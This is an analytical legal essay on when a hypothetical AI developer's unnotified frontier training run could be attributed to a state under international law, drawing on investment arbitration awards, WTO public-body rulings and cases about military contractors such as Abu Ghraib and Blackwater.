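None of the facts about A, B or C amounts to a grant of governmental authority. A is owned by a fund, B has a party committee that gives it no legal power, and C's contract to train a model does not by itself authorise it to act as a public authority.

A statute would change the answer for A only if it dealt with training itself. It might reserve all training above 10^27 operations to the state, empower A to do that training on the state's behalf, set a public purpose such as national defence, and make A's directors answer to parliament for each run. That would satisfy the indicators on conferral, purpose and accountability, and give a claimant a serious argument on content. A declaration that A trains "in the exercise of public authority" would also help. A law that only named A the national AI champion, or required it to promote innovation, would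 be too general.

The statute might also let A requisition chips from private companies or compel them to hand over data. Taking the chips would plainly be a governmental act. Under the approach in *Hamester*, the training that followed would be a separate act, although a claimant could argue that the two were inseparable if A took the chips for that training run and the statute allowed no other use of them. If a tribunal accepted that the training was an exercise of governmental authority, the state would normally remain responsible even if A had breached a limit in the statute.

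Governments write their own statutes, so they have considerable power over whether Article 5 applies. If a state openly makes frontier training a public function, with a named developer and parliamentary oversight, other states can cite that legal text against it. They would have to prove control instead if the state got the same work from the same developer through informal requests, because there would be no legal text to cite.

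## Is state ownership enough?

A sovereign fund owns all of developer A, so A's government can appoint the company's directors, replace its managers and decide what happens to its profits. This does not make A's training the state's conduct, because international law treats a company as separate from the state even when the state owns every share. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state-owned oil company whose seizure of property was not attributable to the state, because nobody proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

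The Commission allows exceptions where the company exercises governmental authority under Article 5, where the separate company is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion", and where the state used its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result". Investment arbitration is the largest source of decisions on these points, but the decisions are not always consistent. The parties usually appoint three arbitrators for a single dispute, and earlier awards do not bind them.

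### From a presumption to one factor among several

State ownership once carried more weight. In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), an Argentine investor in a chemical plant brought a claim over the conduct of a regional development company in Galicia. The tribunal considered the company's structure (who owned and controlled it) and its functions. If the state owned the company, the tribunal presumed that it was a state entity, and Spain had to show otherwise.

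That approach predates the final text of the Articles and does not match the International Court of Justice's requirement of complete dependence for a de facto organ. Later tribunals have generally reversed the burden, treating a company's separate legal personality as a reason to think it is not part of the state and expecting the claimant to prove otherwise. Ownership is still evidence, but even total ownership does not create a presumption of complete dependence. For A, the complaining state would now have to show that the firm was not independent, instead of the government having to explain why it was.

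The table compares eight awards.

| Case | The state's interest | Main evidence of control | Conduct attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nykomb v. Latvia* (2003) | Owned all of the power company Latvenergo | The company had no commercial freedom | Yes |
| *Deutsche Bank v. Sri Lanka* (2012) | Owned all of Ceylon Petroleum | Sri Lanka's own Supreme Court had described "deep and pervasive State control" | Yes |
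| *Flemingo v. Poland* (2016) | Owned the airports enterprise PPL | A transport ministry official said PPL worked "within the structure of the Ministry" | Yes |
| *EDF v. Romania* (2009) | Owned and controlled two companies | The transport ministry used them to end an investor's arrangements at an airport | Yes |
| *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) | Had a public highway authority | The country's military ruler cleared the decision to end a contract | Yes |
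| *Tulip v. Turkey* (2014) | Had some control of a property trust through the housing authority | No proof that the authority directed how the trust handled the contract | No |
| *Gavrilović v. Croatia* (2018) | Tribunal assumed general control | Too little evidence about the acts in dispute | No |
| *Ortiz v. Algeria* (2020) | Owned all of a construction company | No proof of an instruction behind the acts in dispute | No |

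Latvia and Algeria each wholly owned the company in their respective cases, but the results were opposite. The tribunal found that Latvenergo was a "constituent part" or "vehicle" of Latvia because it lacked commercial freedom. In *Flemingo*, the tribunal found that PPL was a de facto organ, and gave more weight to the official's statement than to ownership.

Some of the awards in favour of attribution are weaker authority than the table suggests. The *Nykomb* tribunal did not say which rule of attribution it applied. The *Deutsche Bank* tribunal gave several alternative grounds for attribution but needed none of them, because it had already found that acts of Sri Lanka's Supreme Court and central bank breached the investment treaty. EDF and Bayindir won on attribution but lost their cases because the tribunals did not find that the attributed conduct breached the treaties.

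Tribunals have reached different conclusions about the same company. In *Ampal v. Egypt*, the tribunal attributed the conduct of Egypt's national oil company, EGPC, to the state, and Egypt did not contest the point. In *Unión Fenosa*, the tribunal refused to treat EGPC as a state organ. The English judge Foxton (2026), in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*, lists the features that the *Unión Fenosa* tribunal found insufficient even in combination, including state ownership, public accounting and a board with government appointees. EGPC's independent budget and its ability to act in its own name and for its own account weighed against treating it as an organ.

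Tribunals now look for features that would be unusual in an ordinary company. The *Almås* tribunal, in the Polish farmland case, asked whether the agency performed core governmental functions, took direct day-to-day orders from central government or had no operational autonomy. The *Ortiz* tribunal used the same criteria. A company can be wholly owned by a government and meet none of them.

### General and specific control

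Tribunals applying Article 8's effective control test to a company usually distinguish general control, which is power over the company as a whole, from specific control, which is the use of that power to bring about the act complained of. A claimant has to prove both.

State ownership is evidence only of general control, and not always good evidence. A state can hold a majority of the shares and leave decisions to the managers, or hold a minority and control the company through a shareholder agreement. Ownership alone does not show that the state used its power on a given occasion.

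*Ortiz* shows that even total state ownership may not be enough. The Spanish company Ortiz had entered a joint venture with a construction company wholly owned by Algeria, and a government body had authorised the venture's creation. The tribunal was prepared to accept, "at a pinch", that Algeria had general control. But it found no convincing evidence that Algeria had used that control, by instruction or otherwise, to bring about the three acts that Ortiz complained about. The *Tulip* tribunal reasoned similarly. It accepted that the Turkish housing authority could use the trust to pursue some state purposes, but found no proof that the authority had directed how the trust administered the claimant's contract.

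In *EDF*, by contrast, the evidence concerned the particular decision. The transport ministry wanted auctions for commercial space at Otopeni airport, and it used its power over the two companies to get them. The tribunal also asked whether the companies had acted against what they saw as their own commercial interest. When a company does something its managers think is bad for business, that is good evidence that someone else made the decision. But such evidence should not be required, because a state can also order a company to do something profitable, and the company is still acting on the order if it had no real choice.

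Lawyers disagree about whether a claimant who proves an instruction also needs to prove general control. In *Ortiz*, the tribunal wrote as if every route under Article 8 required control at both levels. Foxton disagrees. He cites James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the final Articles, for the view that where a state actually instructs a corporation, one need look at nothing "other than the directive". Foxton's view fits the wording of Article 8 better, because "instructions" appears as an alternative to "control". The disagreement makes little difference to A, since the fund's ownership is good evidence of general control. It matters more for B, where the state has only 1%.

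An instruction must leave the company little choice. The *Hamester* tribunal held that Ghana's general policy on the fair distribution of cocoa was not an instruction to the Cocoa Board, and an invitation to negotiate would not be one either. An instruction can take any form. An oral order can be enough, and so can an order with no legal force if managers in that country could not realistically refuse it.

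### Is permission enough?

*Bayindir* concerned a Turkish contractor that was building a motorway in Pakistan. The National Highway Authority decided to end the contract, and General Pervez Musharraf, who then ruled the country, gave the decision "express clearance". The tribunal attributed the termination to Pakistan, along with the acts that followed directly from it. It acknowledged that cases about armed intervention might require more control, but thought the approach in those cases was "not always adapted to the realities of international economic law".

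Governments often steer large companies by approving or blocking their plans, so a test based only on orders may miss the usual way states exercise power over their companies. The tribunal in *Staur Eiendom v. Latvia* (2020) also doubted that the cases on armed groups suited investment disputes, although the claimant still failed to prove enough control.

The case against a lower threshold is stronger. The *Bayindir* tribunal identified no special rule that would justify departing from the International Court of Justice's test, which applies whatever the nature of the wrong. The *Hamester* tribunal applied the same test and called it "very demanding". The Ghanaian government knew about the dispute and had discussed it with both sides, but the tribunal held that this did not amount to control of the Cocoa Board.

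Permission differs from an instruction because the idea comes from the company, and the official who approves it may not know the details. If permission were always enough, nearly every important corporate decision in a highly centralised state could count as state conduct, on the assumption that nothing happens there without approval from the top.

*Bayindir* is easier to defend as a decision on unusual facts. One man held most of the power in Pakistan, he personally gave the clearance, and the claimant could prove it. On this reading, the award does not lower the threshold for claimants who can show only that some ministry had no objection.

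### The Korean pension fund

The most closely examined recent case concerns a shareholder vote. In 2015 two companies in the Samsung group, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, agreed to merge. The American hedge fund Elliott owned 7.12% of Samsung C&T and thought the terms undervalued the company. Korea's National Pension Service, which manages the national pension fund, controlled 11.94% and had the deciding vote.

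Foxton reconstructed how the vote came about. On 29 June 2015, President Park Geun-hye told senior aides "to take good care of the NPS voting rights", which they understood as an order to get the merger through. The next day, health ministry officials visited the pension service and told it to leave the decision to its internal investment committee. An expert committee normally decided difficult votes, but it had just rejected a similar merger at another conglomerate. The officials told the staff that "even a little child will know the answer" and instructed them not to mention the minister's involvement.

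The service's researchers had estimated that one Samsung C&T share was worth 0.64 of a Cheil share, but the merger terms offered about 0.35. The chief investment officer then told them to produce a valuation that supported the merger, and the investment committee voted in favour. A Korean court later convicted the health minister of abusing his authority.

Elliott brought a claim under the free trade agreement between Korea and the United States. In 2023 a tribunal held that the pension service was a de facto organ because of its close financial and functional links to the state, and awarded Elliott about $48.5 million. A second American investor, Mason, brought a parallel claim over the same vote, but the majority of its tribunal found that the pension service was not a de facto organ. Four of the six arbitrators who considered the question thought it was.

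Korea challenged the Elliott award in London. In February 2026, Foxton decided the point afresh and held that the service was not a state organ. It had its own budget, considerable day-to-day autonomy and a legal form that Korean law makes available to other bodies. The president could appoint and dismiss its chief executive, but Foxton compared this to the power of any controlling shareholder. He also noted that collecting and investing pension contributions need not be state activities. He called the question difficult and accepted that the tribunal's answer was reasonable.

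Foxton placed the activities of state bodies on a sliding scale from core functions, such as policing, defence, the courts and the treasury, to trading for profit. Core functions can make a body a state organ even if it has its own legal personality. If the body trades for profit, a claimant would have to show an extreme lack of independence. Foxton drew on a 2012 Privy Council decision about Gécamines, the state mining company of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges held that a court should treat a state and its company as one only if their affairs were "so closely intertwined and confused" that the company was not distinct for any significant purpose.

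The pension service had not used governmental authority either, since any shareholder can vote. Foxton would have attributed the vote to Korea under Article 8, because state organs had instructed the service to vote for the merger instead of making its own decision. But he read the trade agreement as containing its own complete list of grounds for attribution, which left out Article 8.

Elliott still had a case. Nobody disputed that the president, her office and the health ministry were part of the state, and Foxton held that their interference was itself a measure that the agreement covered. He sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the interference had caused Elliott's loss. On 30 September 2026 the tribunal again ordered Korea to pay $48.49 million, plus interest and costs. According to Elliott, the tribunal found that the pension service would have opposed the merger without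 the unlawful intervention, and that Korea was liable whether or not the service was a state entity (Choi, 2026, *Korea loses Elliott arbitration again over Samsung merger*). On 28 October the justice ministry said it would not seek to cancel the ruling (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case*).

Korea is therefore paying for what its officials did to the pension service, not for the vote itself. The trade agreement made this possible because it requires the state to treat investors fairly, and officials can breach that duty by giving an order. The invented AI treaty would not allow the same solution, because it covers a state's own training, and a minister's order to train is not a training run. The complaining state would need to attribute A's run to the other state, but it could rely on Article 8, because the invented treaty has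 no list of its own to displace the general rules. The most useful part of the judgment for that purpose is Foxton's finding that the chain of instructions from the president to the pension service would have satisfied Article 8.

Some tribunals are less strict about what counts as a state organ. *Lupaka Gold v. Peru* (2025) concerned the acts of a rural community near the Invicta gold mine, a type of body with a distinct constitutional status in Peru. The arbitrators thought that requiring total state control would involve "a degree of formalism that does not reflect how States actually organize" their affairs (quoted in Foxton). They asked how far the community was integrated into the state's legal structure, and doubted that its separate legal personality mattered much. Under this approach, an ordinary company like A would be unlikely to count as an organ, because it has no comparable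 place in the constitution, but a developer that a statute had made part of a ministry's structure might.

### When the state's company is the claimant

State ownership can also matter when the state-owned company is the claimant. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, hears disputes between a state and a foreign investor but not between two states, so a government that faces a claim from a foreign state-owned company may object that the claimant is really a state. The attribution rules do not govern this question, although some tribunals have used them. A common test comes from Aron Broches, a principal drafter of the centre's founding convention, who thought that a state-owned company could sue unless it was acting as the government's agent or performing an essentially governmental function. In *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* (2017), a Chinese state-owned builder brought a claim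 over its contract for an airport terminal in Sana'a. Yemen pointed to the Chinese state's control of the company, but the tribunal allowed the claim to proceed because the company had acted as a commercial contractor on that project. Outside ICSID, Oschadbank, Ukraine's state savings bank, won a claim against Russia over the loss of its assets in Crimea. The tribunal found an unlawful expropriation, according to IISD's *PCA Tribunal finds that Russia committed an illegal expropriation against Ukrainian bank*. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the 2018 award on 1 July 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russia loses appeal in case over Oschadbank's seized assets in Crimea*. Russia declined to appear before the tribunal, so the case is only weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat a contested objection to a state-owned claimant.

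### Developer A and its owner

If A sued abroad as a private investor, its government could not use a ruling in A's favour to prove that the training was private. The ruling would concern only the project in dispute, so the complaining state would still be free to show that officials had directed the training run.

The fund's ownership of A would not be enough to show this. A's government holds its shares through the fund, so the complaining state may need to prove two links, from the government to the fund and from the fund to A. The *EDF* case shows that a ministry can exercise control through intermediate companies. If the fund is a department of the finance ministry, it is an organ, and its instructions to A are the state's. If it is a separate corporation with independent managers, like the Korean pension service, an order it gave on its own initiative might not be the state's. The complaining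 state would then have to trace the order back to a minister or another official.

Proving that A is a de facto organ would be harder. A developer that sells its models, keeps its own budget and chooses its own research is close to the commercial end of Foxton's scale. The complaining state would need evidence that A could not sign contracts or hire researchers without a ministry's approval, or an official statement, like the one in *Flemingo*, that A operated as part of a ministry.

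Much of what the fund does will not be evidence of who controlled the training run. It may appoint A's directors, approve the accounts and demand higher returns, as a private owner would. But if A's managers proposed a model below the treaty's threshold and the fund's directors, at a ministry's request, made them train a larger one, that would be specific control, much as in *EDF*, even if the larger model later made more money.

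It is less clear whether the state's approval of a run is enough. Suppose A's managers propose the run themselves and the fund agrees to pay for it. Under the approach in *Hamester*, the fund's knowledge and agreement would probably not be enough to attribute the run to the state. If the head of government had personally cleared the run, the complaining state could cite *Bayindir*, but the International Court of Justice would probably require more, such as evidence that officials had set the size of the run or kept control of it once it had begun.

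## How does trade law decide which enterprises are public?

Investment tribunals usually ask whether a state is responsible for a particular act of its company. World Trade Organization (WTO) law can instead classify the company itself as a "public body", which makes the state responsible for every loan or sale by the company that could be a subsidy. Most of the law on this point comes from disputes about Chinese state banks and steel makers.

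The WTO's agreement on subsidies defines a subsidy as a financial contribution "by a government or any public body" that benefits the recipient. Grants, loans, tax exemptions and supplies of goods or services can be financial contributions. If a subsidy goes to particular enterprises or industries and the subsidized imports harm producers in another country, that country can impose countervailing duties, which are extra import duties that offset the subsidy.

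Suppose a Chinese state-owned mill sells steel cheaply to a private firm, which makes pipes for export to the United States. The cheap steel can be a subsidy to the pipe maker if the mill is a public body. If it is a private body, American officials must also prove that the Chinese government "entrusted or directed" it to supply the steel.

### Control or authority

The leading case, DS379, was China's challenge to American duties on steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. According to the WTO's 2011 report, the US Department of Commerce had found that Chinese suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals were public bodies because the government held most of their shares. In some earlier investigations, Commerce had also considered whether the government sat on a company's board, controlled its activities, used it to pursue policy or created it by statute. China asked for the same analysis.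 In three of the four investigations, Commerce replied that it had too little evidence to do this, but it had asked only about ownership.

The United States argued that a public body is any entity the government controls. It said a narrower reading would let governments escape the rules by subsidising through companies they own. China argued that a public body must have governmental authority and use it to perform governmental functions. It relied on Article 5, the rule on companies that exercise governmental authority. The United States replied that the General Assembly had merely taken note of the Articles, and that their finer distinctions might not be customary law.

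A panel accepted the American reading, but the Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, reversed it. The agreement groups governments and public bodies under the word "government" and contrasts them with private bodies. The Appellate Body inferred from this that a public body must share some essential quality with a government, and it identified that quality as governmental authority.

It gave two answers to the worry about evasion. The first was that the agreement's provision on entrustment and direction already covers governments that subsidise through private bodies. The second was that nobody should interpret a treaty on the assumption that a party will try to evade it. The second answer is weak, since treaties contain rules against evasion because some parties do try. The first is better, but it depends on whether investigators can find out what a government has told a company to do.

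Under the Appellate Body's definition, an entity counts as public if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". The Appellate Body described three kinds of evidence:

- A statute or other legal instrument expressly gives the entity authority.
- The entity in fact performs governmental functions, especially as a sustained and systematic practice.
- The government exercises meaningful control over the entity and its conduct, which in some circumstances supports an inference that the entity has governmental authority.

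This is broader than Article 5, because an enterprise can be a public body even if no statute gives it any power.

The Appellate Body used the Articles to help interpret the agreement but did not apply them directly. It thought its definition matched the essence of Article 5, but said the result did not depend on that Article, so it did not decide how far Article 5 reflects customary international law. It also said that attribution under the Articles depends only on the particular conduct, whereas under the subsidies agreement the type of entity also matters. That overstates the difference, because under Article 4 all of a state organ's official conduct is attributed to the state because of the organ's status.

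The Appellate Body ruled against the United States on whether the steel, rubber and petrochemical suppliers were public bodies. It held that a government's majority shareholding in a company does not show that the government meaningfully controls the company, much less that it has given the company governmental authority.

The United States won on whether the state banks that lent to the tyre industry were public bodies. Commerce had cited near-complete state ownership of Chinese banking and a law that required banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. It also cited a report that the government appointed the banks' chief executives and that the Communist Party had significant influence over the choice. The Appellate Body reviewed whether Commerce had supported its conclusion with evidence, and left open whether it would have reached the same conclusion. It did not make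 a general ruling that Chinese state banks are public bodies.

### Meaningful control

The next major ruling, *US – Carbon Steel (India)* (2014), concerned NMDC, an iron-ore miner 98% owned by the Indian government. According to the WTO's report on the case, the government appointed two of NMDC's 13 directors and approved the appointment of seven more. The panel concluded that NMDC was a public body because India meaningfully controlled it.

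The Appellate Body found two mistakes in that reasoning. The panel had treated meaningful control as the definition of a public body, when such control is only evidence of governmental authority. The panel had also relied on India's ability to control NMDC without examining whether India had exercised that control.

The United States argued that a public body is any entity whose resources the government can use as its own. The Appellate Body accepted that ability as relevant evidence but not as a definition. It also rejected India's argument that a public body must have the power to regulate others.

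Meaningful control falls between the general and specific control that investment tribunals distinguish. It is more than general control because the government must actually use its power over the company, but less than specific control because the government need not have used that power to bring about the sale or loan in dispute.

*The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (Regulating for Globalization, 2019) argued that the Appellate Body was quietly restoring the control test it had rejected in 2011. The criticism has some force, because the requirement of authority may add little if proof of control is often enough to infer it. But the two tests still differ, because under the NMDC ruling a power to control an enterprise that the government never uses is not enough to make the enterprise public.

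### One transaction or all of them

China tried to narrow the test in DS437, a later dispute over American duties, by arguing that investigators must show a "clear logical connection" between a government function and the particular transaction. On that view, a state steel maker might perform a government function when it closes mills to carry out an industrial plan, but not when it sells steel to a pipe maker.

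In a 2019 ruling on whether the United States had complied with an earlier decision, the Appellate Body held that investigators need not connect each of an entity's transactions to a government function. According to the WTO's report on the ruling, the inquiry concerns the entity, its core characteristics and its relationship with government, and the entity's conduct can be evidence of these. Once investigators establish that the entity is a public body, all its conduct is attributable to the state for the purpose of deciding whether there is a financial contribution.

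A public body is itself governmental, so the agreement treats its loans like a ministry's, and nobody has to prove that the cabinet ordered them. A private body has no such status, so investigators must link the government to the specific conduct through direction or entrustment. Direction means that the government uses its authority over the private body, with some degree of compulsion. Entrustment means that the government gives the body responsibility for a task.

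It can be hard to prove that a government entrusted or directed private companies to act. The European Union imposed duties on Indonesian biodiesel partly because it thought Indonesia had entrusted or directed private producers to supply cheap palm oil. The EU relied on export taxes and levies that encouraged producers to sell at home, and on the government's influence over the domestic price. In August 2025 a panel held that the EU had breached the agreement by treating these measures as entrustment or direction, as Third World Network reported.

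In a separate opinion in the WTO's *United States – Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China* (DS437, 2019), one Appellate Body member agreed that China should lose on public bodies but called the 2011 definition a mistake that undue respect for precedent had kept in place. The member thought that governmental authority was one way to identify a public body, but that a government's ability to control the entity, or its conduct, to convey financial value could also be enough. Under that test, India's shares in NMDC and its power over the board might well have been enough to make NMDC a public body.

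### The $645 million award

DS437 began in 2012 and concerned duties on 22 Chinese products, from solar panels to steel wire (Daily Sabah, *WTO lets China impose tariffs on $645 million worth of US imports*). On 26 January 2022, arbitrators ruled that China could retaliate by up to $645.121 million a year because the United States had not complied with the WTO's rulings (Raja, 2022, *China can seek $645 million in retaliation in US CVD dispute*).

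The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) blamed "erroneous Appellate Body interpretations", which it said shielded Chinese subsidies. However, China had lost on public bodies by the compliance stage. Third World Network reported that China had won on the US Commerce Department's use of prices from other countries to calculate the benefit, and on whether the subsidies were specific. The award therefore does not measure what the public body test cost the United States.

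### The American criticism

USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the main American critique, argues that the public body test threatens WTO members' ability to counteract trade-distorting subsidies. USTR had already cited the separate opinion in an August 2019 statement. Some later trade agreements define state enterprises by ownership or control, partly in response to the rulings.

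The United States has also argued that its approach fits the 2011 definition. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2024) says that control over the public's economic resources is itself a core function of government. If a tribunal accepted this, a state company would be exercising governmental authority when it handed out public resources, and the two original readings would differ little.

A 2020 statement on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog defended the Appellate Body, calling the USTR report "sophomoric" and noting that the United States had lost more WTO cases than any other country. That record does not show that the public body test is right. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, records the more measured defence that the WTO agreements are often vague and any tribunal has to interpret them.

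The cases provide a better answer to the American complaint, because they show that the test does not prevent a well-resourced authority from acting against state enterprises. Commerce lost in 2011 after asking companies only about ownership. It later prepared a long memorandum on public bodies in China, and in 2019 China failed to show that the findings based on that memorandum applied the wrong legal standard. The test does require extensive evidence about how a foreign government works, which a smaller country may struggle to collect.

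### Appeals into the void

The Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members (AP, *Arbitrator Rules China Can Penalize U.S. Goods*). A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void" and stop the panel's report from becoming binding. The EU appealed the biodiesel ruling in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, 2025, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*). Some WTO members have agreed to use an interim appeal procedure with one another, but Indonesia is not among them (Kometani, 2026).

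The 2011 definition has nevertheless survived. In October 2025, another panel ruled on EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel, in a case that raised the question of whether Indonesia's nickel miners were public bodies. According to the WTO's report, Indonesia and the EU both accepted the 2011 definition, and the panel agreed with the Appellate Body's focus on the entity.

The same dispute concerned Chinese financial support for Indonesian production. The EU had attributed that support to Indonesia because Indonesia had "induced" China to provide it. The panel disagreed because the agreement has a closed list of financial contributions, which does not include one government inducing another. The panel left open whether a state could be responsible for another state's support if it had adopted that support as its own, an idea that resembles Article 11.

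Rubini's *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel* (2026) treats the panel report as the most authoritative analysis of the issue, even though it too was appealed to the defunct Appellate Body. Rubini worries that the report lets governments use the general rules of attribution to broaden subsidy law. In DS379, China had used those rules to narrow it.

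### Computing power and cheap loans

For AI, the question would often be whether a developer's lender or supplier is a public body. Suppose a state bank lends to A at half the market rate. If the bank is a public body, the loan is a financial contribution, and the interest A saves is the benefit. Or suppose a state-owned data centre sells B computing time below the market price. State ownership alone would not make the data centre a public body, but it might be one if officials regularly allocated its capacity among laboratories to carry out national AI policy.

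The data centre's operator might argue that it provides general infrastructure, which the agreement excludes. That argument would be weak if the operator reserved the capacity for a few AI laboratories. The remedy is also limited, because countervailing duties apply only to imported goods. They could apply to a subsidised robot, but a model that foreign customers use online is much harder to fit within the rules.

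A successful subsidy claim would establish that the bank's loan was state support, but only under the subsidies agreement. It would not show that the state trained A's model. Under the invented AI treaty, the complaining state would still have to attribute A's training to the other state through the general rules.

Classifying an entity once is the more useful idea to carry over from trade law. Under Article 8, if a ministry orders one training run, only that run is attributed to the state. If the treaty instead classified A as a public body and attributed all its training to the state, nobody would need to find the order, so secret instructions would be less of an obstacle. But, as with the overall control test, the state would also be responsible for runs it knew nothing about.

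A classification can also become outdated. In DS379, Commerce relied on its findings about Chinese banks from an earlier investigation. The Appellate Body accepted this as an exception, partly because the periods under investigation were only a year apart. A developer's relationship with its government could change between two training runs, especially if the state bought shares in the developer or took over its computing supply.

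The EU suggested in DS437 that an entity with two clearly separate areas of activity might be a public body in only one of them. For a developer with a defence division and a consumer business, this would be a compromise between classifying the whole company and examining each run. The Appellate Body did not include this exception in its test.

Classifying an enterprise as public has milder consequences in trade law than it would under the invented treaty. A public body that sells steel at the market price gives no subsidy, because a subsidy requires a benefit and the buyer receives none. The invented treaty has no similar requirement, so if A's training counted as the state's, every unnotified run above the threshold would be a breach.

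## Does a government contract make a lab's conduct the government's?

Developer C's only tie to the government is a contract with the defence ministry, so the closest precedents involve companies that supply governments with guards, interrogators and fighters.

The main statement of the law on such companies is the Montreux Document of September 2008. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) developed it with experts from 17 governments, including those of the United States, China and Iraq, and more than fifty states now endorse it. It is not binding and aims only to restate existing law. According to the published text, the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), hiring a company "does not in itself engage the responsibility" of the state. The state is responsible for the company's violations if they are attributable to it, in particular in these cases:

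- Armed forces (Article 4): the state has incorporated the company's staff into its regular forces under its own law, or they belong to an organised unit "under a command responsible to the State".
- Governmental authority (Article 5): a law or regulation formally authorises them to carry out functions that state organs normally perform, and they are acting in that capacity.
- Instructions or control (Article 8): the state specifically instructed their conduct, or actually exercised effective control over it.

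The armed forces route can apply to people who never enlisted, if they serve in a unit that answers to a military commander, but it does not extend to their employers. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer. Their actions as officers count as conduct of the United States, but OpenAI's training runs do not.

The *Ortiz* tribunal thought a contract might be one way to confer governmental authority, but the ICRC document requires a law or regulation. On the ICRC document's reading, a defence contract alone can never bring a lab under Article 5. The document also includes "effective control" in its version of Article 8, which suggests that the American and Chinese experts who worked on it could accept the International Court of Justice's strict test.

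A state that hires a contractor has duties even when the contractor's conduct doesn't count as the state's. It may not contract out functions that the laws of war assign to a state agent, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It must also do what it can to make its contractors respect those laws. The invented treaty has no equivalent duty to supervise contractors.

### Abu Ghraib

Between October and December 2003, American soldiers and interrogators from the company CACI Premier Technology abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The abuse included sexual assault, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. CACI was working under a US Army contract, as Saliman (2026) notes in *Not Just High Seas*. The Army had obtained the interrogators through an Interior Department purchasing agreement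 for information technology services.

The soldiers' abuse was plainly the conduct of the United States, even where a contractor suggested it. The interrogators' abuse is harder to attribute. Questioning prisoners in a military jail is the sort of work Article 5 is meant to cover, but a claimant would need a law or regulation that gave CACI's staff the power to do it, and an order for IT services is a poor substitute. The better argument may be that the interrogators worked inside a military operation whose officers assigned them prisoners and wanted intelligence from the questioning. If they abused prisoners to get that intelligence, the abuse was closer to an integral part of the operation than the contras' killings were.

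No international court has ruled on this. The detainees sued the company in American courts in 2008, partly under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that allows some claims by foreigners for violations of international law. Their suit was the only one by Abu Ghraib victims to reach trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represented them. In 2024 a jury awarded each of three plaintiffs $14 million.

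The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. It agreed that the United States was immune from suit. According to Just Security, it rejected CACI's claim to share that immunity as a military contractor because the company had not argued that the government authorised the specific acts. In June the Supreme Court held in another case that courts may not create new claims under the 1789 statute, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the dismissal of the case. It also dismissed as moot CACI's claim for reimbursement from the United States.

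The litigation therefore left attribution undecided, but CACI's defence shows a problem for contractors and their governments. In another Abu Ghraib case, *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a different appeals court barred claims under US state law against contractors who were integrated into combat activities under military command. Facts that protect a company at home would help a foreign government attribute the company's acts to its home state. If C told a domestic court that the defence ministry had ordered its training run, the complaining state could quote the pleading.

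### Nisour Square

Blackwater guards protected American diplomats in Iraq under a State Department contract. On 16 September 2007, guards in one of the company's convoys opened fire in Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. Iraqi authorities counted 17 dead, and American prosecutors charged the guards over 14 of the deaths. The convoy's leader had taken it to the square against an order from Blackwater's command.

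The American courts again dealt with private liability. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. The guard convicted of murder was convicted again at a retrial, and President Trump pardoned all four men in December 2020. Blackwater settled victims' civil claims.

Attribution would have been difficult to establish. Bodyguards protect business executives too, so it is doubtful that escorting diplomats was an exercise of governmental authority. Article 8 would not clearly have applied either, because the State Department had hired the guards to protect people and had not told them to shoot at the traffic. A claimant could reply that armed protection includes deciding when to fire, and that the department had set rules for that decision. The claimant would still have to show that this shooting was part of the protection the department had ordered, which would be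 difficult because the convoy was not supposed to be there.

### Wagner

Russia did not help draft the Montreux Document. For years its officials described the Wagner group, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, as a private business, although Russian law did not provide for private military companies. In June 2023, days after Wagner's fighters mutinied and marched towards Moscow, President Putin said the state had fully financed the group and paid it more than 86 billion roubles in a year.

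That admission refuted the claim that Wagner was privately funded, but under the ruling on the contras, funding does not prove that a state controlled particular operations. The mutiny also weakens the argument that Wagner was merely an instrument of the state, although a court would consider the relationship at the time of each act. Article 5 offers a claimant little help, because Russia gave Wagner no statutory powers.

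*Attribution in International Law* (2024) raises a similar concern that privatisation through lawful outsourcing reduces a state's control and, with it, the state's potential responsibility. A government that wants a model trained could likewise reduce its potential responsibility by leaving more decisions to a private lab.

### Government AI projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It wanted the government to have broad authority to contract with leading AI and data-centre companies, so private companies would still do much of the work even in a project on that scale. The table lists the main possibilities in order of how close the developer is to the state.

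| Who does the training | Likely route | Is an unnotified run above 10^27 operations the state's? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory inside a ministry or army | Article 4 | Yes, every run |
| A contractor that operates a government-owned laboratory | Article 8, possibly Article 5 | Yes for the government's programme, doubtful for research the contractor chose |
| Private partners in a state-led programme | Article 4 for the lead agency, Article 8 for the partners | Yes for runs the programme assigned, no for the partners' own commercial runs |
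| A commercial lab that sells access to a ministry | Article 8 | No, unless the ministry instructed or controlled the run |

Attributing the work of a ministry's own laboratory to the state raises few difficulties. If army engineers train their model in a rented private data centre, the army is still doing the training, because the data centre only supplies the machines.

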